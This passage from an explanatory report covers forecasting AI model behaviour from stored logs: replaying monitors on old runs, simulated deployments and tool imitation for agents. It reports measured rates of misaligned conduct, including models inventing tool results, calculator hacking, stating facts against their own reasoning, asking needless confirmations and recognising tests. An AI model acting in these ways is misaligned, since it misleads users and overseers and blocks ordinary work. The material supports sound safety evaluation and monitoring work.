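
A typical 1,000-token answer has a weight below 0.01, although the average weight is 1. A few answers with very large weights therefore determine the estimate, and the log may not contain any of them. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old model's rate. An agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, so weighting whole runs is unworkable unless the two models are nearly identical.

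The operator can avoid the problem for behaviours that can be identified early in an answer. If the first 20 tokens always reveal whether an answer is a refusal, the weight needs only the ratios for those 20 tokens, and the effective sample is 82% of the log. This doesn't work for deception or coding errors, which may appear anywhere in the answer.

### Replaying a new monitor on old logs

Testing a new monitor on stored runs is much easier, because the agent's text stays the same. If the monitor doesn't intervene in the run, the operator can learn exactly what it would have flagged by giving it each record in order, without any later records. A monitor that reads the whole run first uses information it wouldn't have had live.

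If the monitor can pause or stop a run, the replay is valid only up to the monitor's first intervention. Suppose it raises alarms at steps 20, 45 and 70 of a stored run. In live use it would have paused the run at step 20, and the agent might then have acted quite differently. The operator can count this as one stopped run and measure how early the alarm came, but the log doesn't justify counting three alarms or crediting the monitor with preventing everything after step 20. Replay can test OpenAI's claim that its later monitor would have alerted staff before the Hugging Face break-in, because that claim concerns a first alarm, but the old log can't show what staff or agents would have done next.

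The old monitor limits the test too. If it ended a run at step 40, the log can't show whether the new monitor would have raised an alarm at step 60. Replaying only the runs that finished would leave out many of the worst ones.

### Regenerating answers to old conversations

An operator can avoid weights by having the new model write new answers. OpenAI's simulated deployments, introduced in the first section, do this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off at a randomly chosen user message. The judge that labels the simulated replies also labels real ones after release.

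The method has a clear advantage over ordinary safety tests, which models can often recognise. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

Across three releases and 20 behaviours, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would get much of the ordering right. Predicting changes is harder. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with prompts that had provoked bad answers in the past. Among disallowed kinds of content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right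 in 20 and the prompts in 16.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried forecasting that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of 20 behaviours, and they found no overall advantage in a preregistered test. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed.

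These are some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
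| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that false statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall by 85%, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers estimate that if the simulation had imitated the real environment perfectly, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected one likely cause, a difference in how the simulation and the live product generated replies.

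The team made only some of these forecasts before release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after GPT-5.4 was in use but before the team had looked at the results. They also corrected two errors after seeing the results. The first set also did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates.

The forecasts also depend on which old conversations are used. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues now suspect that they should have used only the most recent traffic. They also left out temporary chats, business and API customers, conversations with attached files, and users who didn't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The forecasts could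 be wrong for this excluded traffic even if they are excellent for the rest.

Regenerated answers can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's public release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and for one fairly common fault. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

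Outsiders can forecast a model's behaviour using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that OpenAI calls a "loose but useful proxy" for its own traffic. Forecasts from 100,000 of those conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These estimates are rough, and the method has been checked only for OpenAI's models and only for chat.

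### When the new model would have changed what came next

Regenerating one reply requires only the conversation before it, but an agent's second action depends on the result of its first. The log holds results only for the actions the old agent took, so if the new agent opens a different file, the log may not contain that file's contents. If the new agent makes the same choice as the old one at 95% of steps, the chance that the logged results still apply is 36% after 20 steps and 8% after 50.

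Letting the new agent act on real systems might cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents, all from traffic for which the company still had the complete code.

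A second model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. This is promising, but the test only measures whether a tool's answer looks real, and a realistic answer may still differ from what the tool would have returned. For example, a made-up list of files can look ordinary but omit the one file that would have led the agent to misbehave. The original run also helps less as the new agent's actions diverge from the old agent's, which is when the operator most needs a forecast.

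Other agents and people are harder still to imitate. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents read one another's messages, so a different message from one of them could have changed what many others did. In the case of the deleted spreadsheet rows, the user's complaint revealed the old model's mistake. If a new model had asked which cells to delete, the user would have answered the question, and the logged complaint would not apply to the new reply. If the new model had made a subtler mistake, nobody would have run its code and complained, so a judge would have to find the mistake without the help of a complaint.
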